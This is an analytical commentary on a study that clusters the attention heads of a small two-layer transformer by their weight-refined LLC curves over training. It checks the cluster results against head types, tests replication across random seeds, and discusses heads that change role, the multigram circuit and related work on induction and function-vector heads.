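The toy examples show that a head's ablation score and its estimated weight-refined LLC (wrLLC) can disagree, but not how often this happens in a trained model. To find out, Wang and colleagues sorted the sixteen heads a second time, using only how each head's refined LLC changes during training, and compared the resulting groups with the types found from attention and ablation. All the heads' curves look alike early in training and diverge later.

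### How the clustering works

For each head $h$, Wang and colleagues estimated the refined LLC at $T$ checkpoints, once on the Pile and once on source code from GitHub. They joined the two curves into one vector of $2T$ numbers:

$$x_h=\left(\hat\lambda_h^{\text{Pile}}(t_1),\dots,\hat\lambda_h^{\text{Pile}}(t_T),\ \hat\lambda_h^{\text{GitHub}}(t_1),\dots,\hat\lambda_h^{\text{GitHub}}(t_T)\right)$$

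Heads with similar curves are then close together in a space with $2T$ dimensions, and a clustering algorithm can divide them into groups without using their types. Wang and colleagues clustered the eight heads of each layer separately, using four algorithms. They had to choose the number of clusters $c$ themselves, and tried two to five with each algorithm.

- Euclidean K-means starts with $c$ centres. It assigns each head to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its heads, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Each round lowers the within-cluster spread $W=\sum_h\lVert x_h-m_h\rVert^2$, where $m_h$ is the centre of the cluster that contains head $h$.
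- Dynamic-time-warping K-means (DTW) works in the same way but may stretch or compress the time axis of a curve before measuring distance.
- Ward's hierarchical clustering starts with eight clusters of one head each. At every step it merges the two clusters whose union raises $W$ the least.
- Shape-based K-means compares the form of the curves and ignores differences in scale and offset.

Three invented curves with four checkpoints each show how much the choice of distance can matter.

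| Curve | Values | Euclidean distance from A | Shape distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 30, 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30, 50, 70, 50 | 61.6 | 0 |
| C | 22, 20, 18, 20 | 17.0 | 0.5 |

By Euclidean distance, A is much closer to C than to B, because A and C both stay around 20. But A rises to a peak at the third checkpoint, as B does, and C has its lowest value there. The shape distance, in its usual form, subtracts the mean of each curve, slides one curve along the other, and takes one minus the highest correlation it finds. Since B is exactly twice A plus 10, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. The correlation between A and C is −1 without any shift and reaches 0.5 if we shift C by two checkpoints. (Wang and colleagues describe their version as a custom implementation and print no formula, so theirs may differ in detail.)

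Dynamic time warping (DTW) mainly discounts differences in timing. If curve A has the values 10, 20, 30, 40, a curve with the values 10, 10, 20, 30 goes through the same rise one checkpoint later. The Euclidean distance between them is 17.3. DTW can align the rise from 10 to 30 in both curves, so only the difference between their final values remains, and the distance is 10.

The shape of a curve seems more relevant than its height for finding heads that develop in the same way, but height also matters for finding heads that are similarly complex. Wang and colleagues used Euclidean K-means for their final classification. They report that standardising the curves first, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, made little difference to the clusters.

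### Measuring the agreement

Wang and colleagues compare the clusters with the types by eye. The adjusted Rand index puts a number on the comparison by looking at pairs of heads. Eight heads form 28 pairs. Let $r$ be the number of pairs with the same type, $s$ the number of pairs in the same cluster, and $a$ the number of pairs for which both are true. Then

$$\text{ARI}=\frac{a-rs/28}{\tfrac12(r+s)-rs/28}$$

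The term $rs/28$ is the expected value of $a$ if we dealt the heads at random into clusters of the same sizes. The index is 1 if the clusters match the types exactly, around 0 for a random grouping, and negative if the agreement is worse than chance.

For example, suppose the first layer splits into two clusters, one with the five multigram heads and the other with heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5. The multigram heads form ten pairs and the two previous-token heads form one, so $r=11$. The clusters have ten and three pairs, so $s=13$. In all eleven same-type pairs, the two heads share a cluster, so $a=11$. The expected value is $11\times13/28=5.11$, and the index is $(11-5.11)/(12-5.11)=0.85$.

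We calculated all the index values in this section from the cluster memberships that Wang and colleagues list in their figure legends.

### The second layer

In the tables, each pair of braces encloses the head numbers of one cluster, so {6,7} in this one means heads 1:6 and 1:7.

| Clusters | Grouping of the second-layer heads | Found by | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | {6,7} {0,1,2,3,4,5} | Euclidean, Ward, shape | 1.00 |
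| 2 | {3,5,6,7} {0,1,2,4} | DTW | 0.16 |
| 3 | {6,7} {0,4} {1,2,3,5} | Euclidean, Ward, shape | 0.46 |
| 3 | {6,7} {0,1,4} {2,3,5} | DTW | 0.40 |
| 4 | {6,7} {3,5} {0,4} {1,2} | Euclidean, Ward, DTW | 0.22 |
| 4 | {6,7} {5} {0,4} {1,2,3} | Shape | 0.28 |
| 5 | {6} {7} {3,5} {0,4} {1,2} | Euclidean, Ward, DTW | 0.17 |
| 5 | {6,7} {5} {0,4} {1,3} {2} | Shape | 0.17 |

With two clusters, three of the four algorithms separate the induction heads from the multigram heads without a mistake. DTW instead puts the Dyck heads 1:3 and 1:5 with the induction heads. This grouping doesn't match the four head types, but it makes some sense because it roughly separates heads that follow a rule from heads that mostly store phrases, a contrast Wang and colleagues also draw.

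The index falls as the number of clusters rises, and much of this fall is unavoidable. The second layer has only two types, so every additional cluster has to separate heads of the same type. Counting the Dyck heads as their own type is a fairer test of the four-cluster result, and it raises the index for the grouping that three algorithms share from 0.22 to 0.59. The remaining error is that the other four multigram heads are split into two pairs, 1:0 with 1:4 and 1:1 with 1:2. Wang and colleagues say that their ablation analysis shows no obvious reason for this split.

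With five clusters, three algorithms also separate the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, from each other. The GitHub half of the vector probably causes this, because at the end of training the two heads have nearly identical wrLLCs on the Pile, but 1:6 has a much higher wrLLC on code.

### The first layer

| Clusters | Grouping of the first-layer heads | Found by | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | {1,4,5} {0,2,3,6,7} | All four | 0.85 |
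| 3 | {1,4} {5} {0,2,3,6,7} | Euclidean, shape | 1.00 |
| 3 | {1,4,5} {6,7} {0,2,3} | DTW, Ward | 0.36 |
| 4 | {1,4} {5} {6,7} {0,2,3} | Euclidean, Ward | 0.50 |
| 4 | {1,5} {4} {6,7} {0,2,3} | DTW | 0.34 |
| 4 | {1,4} {5} {7} {0,2,3,6} | Shape | 0.68 |
| 5 | {1,4} {5} {6} {7} {0,2,3} | Euclidean | 0.41 |
| 5 | {1} {4} {5} {6,7} {0,2,3} | DTW | 0.41 |
| 5 | {1,4} {5} {6,7} {0} {2,3} | Ward | 0.31 |
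| 5 | {1,4} {5} {7} {2} {0,3,6} | Shape | 0.41 |

With two clusters, all four algorithms separate the positional heads from the multigram heads, which is the best possible match to three types. With three clusters, Euclidean and shape-based K-means recover the three types exactly, but DTW and Ward's method group the current-token head 0:5 with the previous-token heads and split the multigram heads instead.

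The paper's text instead groups the multigram head 0:0 with the previous-token and current-token heads in the first split, and says that either 0:5 or 0:0 breaks away from that group at three clusters. The index at two clusters would then be 0.34 instead of 0.85. In the legends, however, none of the sixteen first-layer clusterings puts 0:0 with a positional head. The passage also appears in the preprint by Wang and colleagues, so the error, if it is one, dates from October 2024 or earlier.

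The quality scores printed beside the clusters support the legends. One of them, the Calinski-Harabasz index, is

$$\text{CH}=\frac{B/(c-1)}{W/(8-c)}$$

where $W$ is again the within-cluster spread and $B$ is the spread between clusters. Since $B+W$ is the same for every grouping of the same heads, we can work backwards from each printed score to the share of the total spread that remains inside the clusters.

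| Grouping | CH | Share of spread within clusters |
|---|---|---|
| {1,4,5} {0,2,3,6,7} | 19.07 | 23.9% |
| {1,4} {5} {0,2,3,6,7} | 10.52 | 19.2% |
| {1,4,5} {6,7} {0,2,3} | 20.38 | 10.9% |
| {1,4} {5} {6,7} {0,2,3} | 20.21 | 6.2% |

If the legends are right, the last grouping turns into the first by merging 0:5 with {1,4} and {6,7} with {0,2,3}. Each middle grouping includes one of these merges. Each merge adds a fixed amount to the spread, so the first share should equal the sum of the two middle shares minus the last, and 19.2 + 10.9 − 6.2 does equal 23.9. If the first grouping had included 0:0 among the positional heads, this match would be a coincidence. The passage in the text may describe an earlier version of the clustering, for example one fitted to other data.

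### Does the partition by type coincide with the clusters?

The caption of the main figure says that the partition of the heads by type "coincides" with the Euclidean K-means clusters. According to the legends, this is correct for three clusters in the first layer and two in the second. The caption mentions only wrLLC curves, but the clustering also used the GitHub values.

The first layer has a less visible problem. K-means tries to minimise $W$, but depending on where its centres start, it can stop at a grouping that is not the best one. The table above shows that this happened at three clusters, where k-means stopped at the grouping by type. That grouping leaves 19.2% of the spread inside the clusters, while the one found by DTW and Ward's method leaves only 10.9%. Ward's method also supports this without relying on the printed scores. Going from four clusters to three, it merged 0:5 with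 the previous-token heads because this raised $W$ less than any other merge, including the one that would have produced the types.

So the types are not the best three-cluster solution by the Euclidean K-means criterion. With more starting positions, the algorithm would probably have returned a tighter grouping, and the index would have dropped from 1 to about 0.36. The caption is accurate about what the algorithm returned, but the exact match in the first layer depended partly on luck.

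Shape-based K-means, which uses a different distance, also finds the types at three clusters, so the match is not just an artifact of Euclidean K-means. Wang and colleagues recommend a majority vote among the algorithms, with extra weight for the shape-based one. At three clusters in the first layer, the algorithms split two against two, and the extra weight decides the vote in favour of the types. The evidence for treating head 0:5 as a separate group is therefore weaker than the evidence for separating the positional heads from the multigram heads, which all four algorithms do.

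### Ablation scores over training

Ablation scores computed throughout training also produce a curve for every head, and several types stand out in these curves too.

The scores of the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4 increase during LM4, when the induction heads that rely on them form. The score of the induction head 1:7 also rises clearly in LM4. The score of the current-token head 0:5 starts to rise towards the end of LM2, peaks during LM4 and then declines, most visibly with resampling ablation.

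Other heads are harder to place from the ablation curves alone. The induction head 1:6 is less distinct than 1:7, although its curve still has a different shape from the multigram heads' curves. The multigram head 0:0 has much higher scores than the other first-layer multigram heads for most of training and reaches a similar level only in LM5. Sorting the heads by their ablation curves might well have put 0:0 in a type of its own. Its wrLLC curve is also somewhat higher than those of the other multigram heads, but has a similar shape.

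Wang and colleagues conclude that heads 0:5 and 1:6 are easier to identify from the wrLLC, and that ablation is better at showing that 0:0 was unusual. They didn't cluster the ablation curves, so the comparison rests on visual impressions. Doing so would be simple, and would show whether the wrLLC curves group the heads by type better than ablation curves do or whether any reasonable measure of importance over training gives similar groups.

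At the end of training, the two approaches agree on the head types, and Wang and colleagues report that the order of the heads by resampling score is also very close to their order by wrLLC, though they give no correlation coefficient. The Hessian trace, another measure of how sharply the loss curves, produces a similar order too. Some similarity is expected because wrLLC estimates, like ablation scores, depend partly on how steep the loss is. The close match therefore doesn't show whether the true wrLLCs would have the same order.

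If the final order is nearly the same, the wrLLC can add to a classification mainly by showing how the values change over training. Wang and colleagues similarly say that they could not have clustered the heads without seeing how the values evolved. Estimating these curves takes far more computation than ablating a head, which only requires running the model on some text. Each estimate uses four chains of 200 draws, so sixteen heads need 12,800 sampling steps per checkpoint and dataset if each draw takes one step. The entire original training run took 50,000 steps.

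### The number of multigrams a head has stored

If the wrLLC measures the information in a head's weights, a head that stores more multigrams should have a higher wrLLC. To test this, Wang and colleagues used the same 1,000 tokens in context where ablating a head hurts the model's predictions most, and counted the distinct multigrams among them. They counted distinct pairs of opening and closing tokens for Dyck patterns, distinct sets of tokens for skip n-grams, and distinct sequences for n-grams. The head's multigram count is the sum of these three numbers.

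The count correlates with the final wrLLC in both layers, with an $r^2$ of 0.78 in the first layer and 0.81 in the second. In the second layer, heads 1:6, 1:5 and 1:7 have the smallest counts and 1:0 has the largest. In the first layer, 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 have the smallest counts and 0:0 has the largest.

The samples are very small. The plot's caption implies that the fits include only the multigram heads, though this is uncertain because the plot also shows the other heads. If only the multigram heads are included, the fits have five points in the first layer and six in the second. By our calculation, correlations at least this strong would occur by chance in about 5% and 1.5% of cases, respectively.

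The count measures how varied a head's most important predictions are. It comes from too few positions to cover everything the head has stored. Head 1:5, for example, has one of the lowest counts because it deals almost only with Dyck patterns and there are few kinds of bracket and quotation mark, although closing nested ones is not trivial. Counting patterns also gives equal weight to the pair "(" and ")" and a rare four-token phrase.

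The count and the wrLLC come from separate procedures, ablation and random changes to the weights, so their correlation is some evidence that the wrLLC reflects how much a multigram head has memorised, as well as separating it from other types. But the correlation could also arise if heads that matter more for the loss both affect a greater variety of phrases and have higher estimates because their losses are steeper. Training models on synthetic text with a known number of phrases could distinguish these explanations.

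### How much of the agreement was built in

An exact match between a random grouping and the head types would be unlikely but not astonishing. There are 28 ways to choose two heads out of eight, so a random choice would find the two induction heads once in 28 attempts on average. In the first layer, there are 168 ways to divide eight heads into groups of five, two and one. These odds apply only if the number of clusters was fixed beforehand, but Wang and colleagues chose it by visual inspection, using three and four clusters for the first layer and two and four for the second. According to their contribution statement, Jesse Hoogland led the classification of the heads and performed the clustering analyses, so whoever chose the counts probably knew the types.

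Researchers often use quality indices to choose the number of clusters without labels, and Wang and colleagues calculated three. The silhouette score compares each head's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster and runs from −1 to 1. The Calinski-Harabasz index compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them. The Davies-Bouldin index compares the spread of each cluster with its distance from the neighbour it overlaps most, and lower values are better. The results for Euclidean K-means in the first layer are as follows.

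| Clusters | Silhouette | Calinski-Harabasz | Davies-Bouldin | ARI with the types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **0.58** | 19.07 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 10.52 | 0.39 | **1.00** |
| 4 | 0.38 | **20.21** | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 15.60 | **0.34** | 0.41 |

The best number of clusters is two, four or five, depending on which of the three indices is used. The clusters match the head types only when there are three, which is not the best number by any index and gives the lowest Calinski-Harabasz value. In the second layer, the clusters match the types when there are two, which is the best number by the silhouette score, but five is best by the other two indices.

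Wang and colleagues say that these indices didn't work well, probably because there are only eight curves per layer and because distance-based scores may miss similarity in shape. The first reason is convincing. For example, a cluster with a single head has no spread, which makes groupings with many clusters look better. The second reason is harder to accept, because their final classification uses Euclidean K-means, which minimises the same kind of distance. It is not obvious why Euclidean distance should be suitable for finding the clusters but not for judging them.

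The GitHub values also make the clustering more likely to separate induction heads from multigram heads. Code contains a lot of repeated names and syntax, so Wang and colleagues expected induction heads to have higher values on code than on the Pile, and second-layer multigram heads to have lower ones. They found both. Half of each head's vector therefore comes from data on which the two types should differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at one checkpoint an induction head has a value of 20 on the Pile and 30 on code, and a multigram head has 30 and 15. The Pile then adds 100 to the squared distance between the two heads, and code adds 225.

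The clustering therefore tests two refined LLCs together, not the wrLLC alone. The result still isn't circular, since the expected difference could have failed to appear. Wang and colleagues report that shape-based K-means worked best when they fitted it only to the Pile values. If so, the wrLLC curves contain much of the information by themselves, but the published memberships all come from the combined vectors.

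The labels also make agreement easier. Every head without another type counts as a multigram head, so in the second layer the clustering only had to separate two heads from the rest. Clustering each layer separately also helps, because no algorithm had to distinguish a previous-token head from an induction head. But nothing forced the remaining heads to have similar curves. If they had been a mixture of unrelated heads, we might expect the two-cluster solutions to split them up before separating the induction or positional heads. This happened only with DTW in the second layer.

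### Three further training runs

The strongest test uses three more models, which Wang and colleagues trained with different random seeds (numbers that determine the initial weights, among other things), because these models had no influence on the clusters. The researchers sorted the new models' heads into the shape-based clusters from the original model, seed 1. Some clusters received no heads, so the procedure probably assigns each head to the existing cluster with the most similar centre instead of fitting new clusters.

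In the second layer, the induction cluster contains exactly the induction heads in all three new models, whether we use two, three, four or five clusters. These heads are 1:0 in seed 2, 1:6 in seed 3, and 1:1 and 1:3 in seed 4. (Head 1:6 is also an induction head in seed 1, but this is a coincidence.) If we picked the same numbers of heads at random from the second layer of each model, we would get all three models right about once in 1,800 attempts. This is better evidence than the perfect index for the original model, because nobody could adjust the clusters to fit the new heads.

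The first layer is less consistent. The table shows the results for three clusters, the number that separates the types in the original model.

| Run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Assigned to the previous-token cluster | Assigned to the current-token cluster | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 0:1 | 0:4, 0:6 | 0.58 |
| Seed 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 0:4 | 0:2, 0:3, 0:5, 0:6, 0:7 | 0.16 |
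| Seed 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1.00 |

In seed 4, the clusters match the head types exactly. In seed 2, one extra head, 0:4, is grouped with the current-token head, but this mistake disappears with four or five clusters. Wang and colleagues call the misplaced head a previous-token head in their text, whereas their figure caption lists only 0:1 as one for this run. The caption is more likely to be right, since they also write that two of the four runs have only one previous-token head. If 0:4 were a previous-token head, the index would be 0.85.

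In seed 3, the clusters mostly fail to match the head types. They pick out the previous-token head at three, four and five clusters, but the current-token cluster also includes four multigram heads, and the current-token head 0:2 doesn't have a cluster to itself at any cluster count. With two clusters, the index is −0.14, slightly worse than chance.

One possible reason is that seed 1 has only one current-token head, 0:5, so the centre of that cluster is that head's curve, including any quirks or sampling noise. The previous-token cluster averages over two heads. A better procedure would fit the clusters to several models at once and test them on the others. With four models, each could be left out in turn.

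The new runs are also a limited test of the types. They use the same architecture and training recipe as the original, so success doesn't show that the clusters would carry over to a different kind of model. Wang and colleagues also state the labels less firmly than for the original model, saying that the remaining heads "seem to be" multigram heads. In all the runs, including those in which the LLC of the whole model never dips, the refined LLCs of the multigram heads start to fall after LM2.

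The finer divisions among the multigram heads are harder to check. With four or five clusters, shape-based K-means separates the bracket head 1:5 from the original model's other heads. With four clusters, seeds 2 and 4 each have two second-layer heads in the same cluster as 1:5, but seed 3 has none there with either four or five. Seed 3 may have no head that specialises in brackets, or it may have one with a different curve. Finding out would require repeating the analysis of tokens in context on its second-layer heads.

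## Heads whose role changes during training

The sixteen labels describe the model at step 50,000, the end of training. To check whether they also hold earlier, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis of tokens in context at step 8,500, the boundary between LM3 and LM4. At that point the induction heads haven't formed, and the two-layer model has only recently begun to behave differently from a one-layer transformer.

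| Head | Step 8,500 | Step 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0:0 | Attends to earlier spaces; predicts "ago" in time spans | n-grams, especially prepositional phrases; "ago" only as the end of a word |
| 0:1, 0:4 | Simple n-grams | Previous-token heads |
| 0:7 | Trigrams such as "Fitzgerald"; "than" in comparisons | Brackets and similar pairs |
| 0:5, 1:6, 1:7 | Simple multigrams | Current-token head (0:5) and induction heads |
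| 1:0 | No visible part in predicting "ago" | Predicts "ago" in time spans |

Someone labelling the heads by ablation alone at step 8,500 would probably have called all sixteen multigram heads. The other types appear only later. The comparison uses just two checkpoints, so the changes could have happened at any time in LM4 or LM5.

### Head 0:0 and the spaces

At step 8,500, head 0:0 spreads its attention over all single-space tokens earlier in the text. Such tokens are common because the small vocabulary often leaves a space separate from the word after it. By the end of training this pattern has largely disappeared, and 0:0 helps with ordinary n-grams such as "plenty of room". Wang and colleagues say the exact function of the early pattern is unknown.

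The head may measure roughly how many spaces there have been. Attention weights sum to one, so a head can't add up the spaces directly, but the share of attention on spaces can grow with their number. Suppose each space has an exponentiated attention score of 1 and the exponentiated scores of all other tokens sum to 4. One space then gets 20% of the attention, four spaces get 50% and twelve get 75%.

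Some independent evidence suggests that the model learns to handle spaces at about this time. *Embryology of a Language Model* describes each next-token prediction by the susceptibilities of the model's sixteen heads, and plots the predictions in two dimensions so that similar ones lie close together. At step 900, predictions of different kinds of token are hardly separated. During LM2 and LM3, some predictions of spaces, newlines and similar tokens move away from the rest and begin to form a "spacing fin", which the paper links to counting space tokens. This timing matches the early behaviour of 0:0 but doesn't show that 0:0 does the counting. Ablating 0:0 at step 8,500 and measuring the loss on spacing tokens alone would test this directly.

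Head 0:0 looks unusual in its ablation scores until LM5, while Wang and colleagues credit the weight-refined LLC (wrLLC) with showing that it matures into a multigram head. That claim is hard to reconcile with their passage on the clusters, which sets 0:0 apart from the other multigram heads and disagrees with the figure legends. If that passage were right, the wrLLC curves would show that 0:0 was once unusual just as well as ablation does, but they would be weaker evidence that it is a multigram head.

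According to the legends, 0:0 shares a cluster with another multigram head in fifteen of the sixteen first-layer clusterings, and only Ward's method with five clusters isolates it. If the legends are right, the wrLLC gives the right final label for 0:0 but mostly misses its early role. Its advantage over ablation is also small, because ablation no longer sets 0:0 apart at the end of training either.

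A single label for a whole curve can't represent a change of role. Clustering the curves separately before and after step 8,500 would be more informative, since it could show whether head 0:0 changes groups.

### The previous-token heads before the induction circuit

Heads 0:1 and 0:4 seem to start out as simple n-gram heads, even though Hoogland and colleagues found that these heads' attention to the previous token was already rising in LM2 and LM3. A head can attend to the previous token and predict n-grams at the same time. In P/y/th, for example, such a head attends from "th" to "y" and adds information about "y" to the residual stream at "th". The unembedding can use this information directly to raise the score of "on", so removing the head makes the trigram prediction worse.

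Once the induction heads have formed and rely on the same information, removing the first-layer head also damages induction, and the list of its most affected tokens in context changes. This can happen even if the head has attended to the same position and written the same vector throughout. A head's role under ablation may therefore change because of the parts of the network that use its output. Researchers could compare the attention patterns and the value and output matrices of 0:1 and 0:4 at the two checkpoints to find out how much the heads themselves changed.

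### Phrases that move to the second layer

At step 8,500, ablating head 0:0 harms predictions of "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago". By the end of training, ablating 1:0 harms these predictions instead, although 1:0 had no visible role in them earlier. Head 0:0 still matters for "ago" only where it completes a word such as "Santiago" or "archipelago". Similarly, 0:7 at first helps to complete "more … th" with "an", but 1:1 has this role by the end.

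Wang and colleagues describe this as migration, and the trained model clearly depends on different heads for these phrases than it did earlier in training. It is less clear that the first-layer heads have stopped contributing to their prediction, because a phrase can drop off a head's list of 1,000 most affected tokens in context while the head's contribution stays the same.

In an invented example where all the alternatives to "ago" count as one token, 0:0 adds 4 to the score of "ago" at both checkpoints. At step 8,500, the rest of the model scores "ago" 2 below the alternative, so the intact model scores it 2 above, and removing 0:0 raises the loss from 0.13 to 2.13. Later, partly because of 1:0, the rest of the model scores "ago" 1 above the alternative. Removing 0:0 now raises the loss only from 0.01 to 0.31, which might not be enough to make the list. Measuring what 0:0 adds directly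 to the score of "ago" at each checkpoint would distinguish forgetting from this kind of overlap.

The number of known cases is also small. Jesse Hoogland told Daniel Filan in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the researchers could verify the migration of a multigram between layers in "a handful of cases". Tracing all the phrases on each head's list at step 8,500 would show whether "ago" and "than" are typical.

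### Head 0:7 and the brackets

At step 8,500, the tokens most affected by removing head 0:7 include the ends of words such as "Fitzgerald", "transient" and "transformation", each a trigram in this vocabulary. By the end of training, none of these trigrams is among the most affected, and removing 0:7 harms much the same predictions as removing the bracket head 1:5.

The automatic tests recognise only 23.4% of head 0:7's final tokens in context as Dyck patterns. Wang and colleagues read the others and found many Dyck patterns that the tests had missed. For example, the rule for telling an opening quotation mark from a closing one requires a neighbouring character that isn't a letter, which is sometimes too strict. Other cases only resemble brackets, such as text in capitals with several spaces on either side. Most of the rest seem to be skip n-grams. The Dyck label for 0:7 therefore depends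 on human judgement much more than the label for 1:5, where the tests explain 98%.

Head 0:7 also attends differently from the second-layer Dyck heads, which attend mainly to the opening item that the next token will close. It spreads its attention widely, but it could still supply information that a later head needs to find the opening bracket. Wang and colleagues call 0:7 a "Dyck-support head" for this reason, and they suspect that other first-layer multigram heads changed in a similar way.

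### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues hypothesise that multigram heads in both layers memorise simple phrases independently until about the end of LM3. In their account, the first-layer heads then lose some of these phrases and begin to pass information to the second-layer heads, which specialise in more complex patterns such as nested brackets. They call this cooperation the multigram circuit and tested it in three ways.

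**Comparison with a one-layer model.** A one-layer transformer can learn simple multigrams but can't combine heads from different layers. Wang and colleagues trained such a model, $M$, with the same recipe and used its predictions in place of real text when they estimated the data-refined LLC (drLLC) of each head. The loss is then the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

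$$\ell_n(w;M)=\frac{1}{n(K-1)}\sum_{i,k}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(M(S^i_{\le k})\,\Vert\,f_w(S^i_{\le k})\right)$$

Here $S^i_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of text $i$, and $f_w$ gives the two-layer model's probabilities for the next token. They interpret the result as how much information a head holds about patterns that one layer can predict.

Early in training, these values closely follow the ordinary wrLLCs, but the two begin to separate around LM3. From then on, the values fall for the first-layer multigram heads but keep rising until LM5 for the second-layer multigram heads. They also fall for the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, which is easy to explain because these heads are shifting away from predicting simple multigrams. The drop in the first-layer multigram heads is more surprising, because ablation suggests that they mainly predict multigrams throughout training.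 Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a change in what those heads do.

However, a falling value need not mean that a head has lost information. The estimator assumes that the two-layer model's weights are near a minimum of this loss, which stops being true as the model becomes better than $M$. Suppose that after "(see [3] for details" $M$ gives ")" a probability of 0.6 and "]" 0.4, while the two-layer model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.31. A random change to a head that made the two-layer model give the same probabilities as $M$ would reduce the divergence to zero, although the ordinary loss on ")" would rise by 0.41. Such changes lower the estimate. The values could therefore fall because a head has started to do something that $M$ can't do, which would also fit the hypothesis but wouldn't show that the head had lost information.

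In a second, causal test, Wang and colleagues used path patching to measure how much head 1:5 relies on the five first-layer multigram heads. They ran it on synthetic sentences with nested and non-nested parentheses.

1. Mean-ablate the five heads, run the model, and save the output of 1:5.
2. Run the model again without any ablation, but replace the output of 1:5 with the saved one.
3. Compare the loss with that of the intact model.

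In the second run, the five heads still affect the predictions directly and through the other second-layer heads, so any rise in loss must come from head 1:5 not receiving their normal output. Ablating them in the usual way would mix this effect with all their others.

With nested parentheses, the procedure raises the loss from about the time Wang and colleagues expected the first-layer heads to change role. With unnested parentheses, it also raises the loss somewhat during LM4, but the effect is small by the end of LM5. The unnested sentences are a useful control because mean-ablating five heads gives 1:5 inputs that it never had in training, which could raise the loss even if the heads normally gave it no information about parentheses. If this were the whole explanation, we would expect the loss to rise on unnested sentences too, unless nested predictions are easier to disrupt.

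The test doesn't show which of the five heads matters, so it is not specific evidence for 0:7. Patching the heads one at a time would show which one does. The test also covers only one of the six second-layer multigram heads and only parentheses in artificial sentences, whereas the hypothesis is about multigram heads in general.

**K-composition.** The third test uses the kind of composition score that Hoogland and colleagues had used to find the first-layer heads of the induction circuit. For a first-layer head $a$ and a second-layer head $b$, the K-composition score is

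$$C_K(a,b)=\frac{\lVert W^b_{QK}W^a_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W^b_{QK}\rVert_F\,\lVert W^a_{OV}\rVert_F}$$

The matrix $W^a_{OV}$ combines the value and output matrices of $a$, and $W^b_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices of $b$. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is zero if $b$'s keys don't depend on anything $a$ writes. In this model, two heads with unrelated weights would score about $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 0.06, because the stream has 256 dimensions. Two heads that each use their 32 dimensions equally can't score above $1/\sqrt{32}$, or 0.18, so even a small score can reflect close alignment.

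Wang and colleagues found that composition scores between first-layer and second-layer multigram heads fall during LM2 and start rising again in LM4. Each first-layer multigram head shows this reversal, and its scores with the different second-layer multigram heads move closely together. Over the same period, composition between multigram heads and induction heads begins to fall. This pattern is consistent with a group of heads starting to work together.

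The composition scores are calculated only from weights, though, so they don't show what information passes between the heads or whether it affects any predictions. The pattern also isn't unique to multigram heads, since the current-token head 0:5 composes much more strongly with the second-layer multigram heads towards the end of LM4, before the scores fall sharply again. If cooperation displaced the simple multigrams, we might expect the first-layer values to start falling when the composition scores start to recover. In the one-layer comparison, however, the values fall from LM3, and the composition scores recover only in LM4.

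Composition through the keys also can't fully explain nested brackets. In "(see [3] for details", the model should close "(" because "]" has already closed "[". The key at "[" depends only on tokens up to that point, so it can't encode that "]" comes later. It could encode that "[" is inside another bracket, and the query at "details" could encode that only one bracket is still open. Head 1:5 could then match depths and attend to "(". A first-layer head with widely spread attention, like 0:7, could track depth. This mechanism is speculative, and it would need composition through the queries as well as the keys. Path patching covers both because it changes everything that 1:5 reads from the five heads.

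In the interview with Filan, Hoogland said that the multigram circuit appears to be "every bit as fundamental as the induction circuit", but the evidence for the induction circuit is much stronger. Researchers have found it in many models and have tested its separate steps, while the causal evidence for the multigram circuit comes from one second-layer head and one synthetic dataset. Hoogland also said, "We still don't fully understand this model".

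### Changing roles in larger models

Heads in larger models also change roles. In the best-known case, induction heads become function-vector (FV) heads, whose outputs encode a task. Yin and Steinhardt studied twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that FV heads are mainly responsible for learning a task from examples. Adding the outputs of these heads to a model's computation can make it perform the task without useful examples.

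The induction scores again come from attention, here on random sequences of 50 tokens followed by a copy, while the FV score measures a causal effect. Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in prompts with ten examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts and measured how much the model's output for the right answer rose. They averaged this increase over 37 tasks.

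In seven of the twelve models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. These percentages are based on few heads, since the top 2% is about 20 heads in a model with 1,024 and only one in the smallest model, which has 48. The two scores are still related. FV heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for FV.

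Overlap between induction heads and function vector (FV) heads can make ablation results misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated the heads with the highest induction scores, the model became worse at learning tasks from examples. When they kept the top FV heads intact, ablating induction heads did little more damage than ablating random heads in models with over a billion parameters. Ablating FV heads while keeping the top induction heads still did substantial damage. The induction heads seemed important for these tasks mainly because some were also FV heads.

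Yin and Steinhardt tracked these changes across eight checkpoints of each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many of the final FV heads had early induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads, but their induction scores fell as their FV scores rose. No head changed from an FV head to an induction head, which is less striking given that there were hardly any FV heads to convert during the first 16,000 steps.

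Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Induction may be an early version of the FV mechanism, which replaces induction once it works better. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They consider the second explanation harder to reconcile with their finding that FV heads without high induction scores matter a lot. As with "ago" in the two-layer model, a falling score doesn't by itself show that a head has lost its earlier function.

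*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), a preprint covering three models with about a billion active parameters, each at ten points in training, shows that induction heads can develop differently after their scores fall. Screening heads within the first 0.3–2% of the training tokens finds two thirds of the final induction heads, but only 29–33% of the heads in either the early or the final set appear in both. If the two figures describe the same early set, a final circuit of twelve heads would correspond to an early one of about twenty, of which eight remain.

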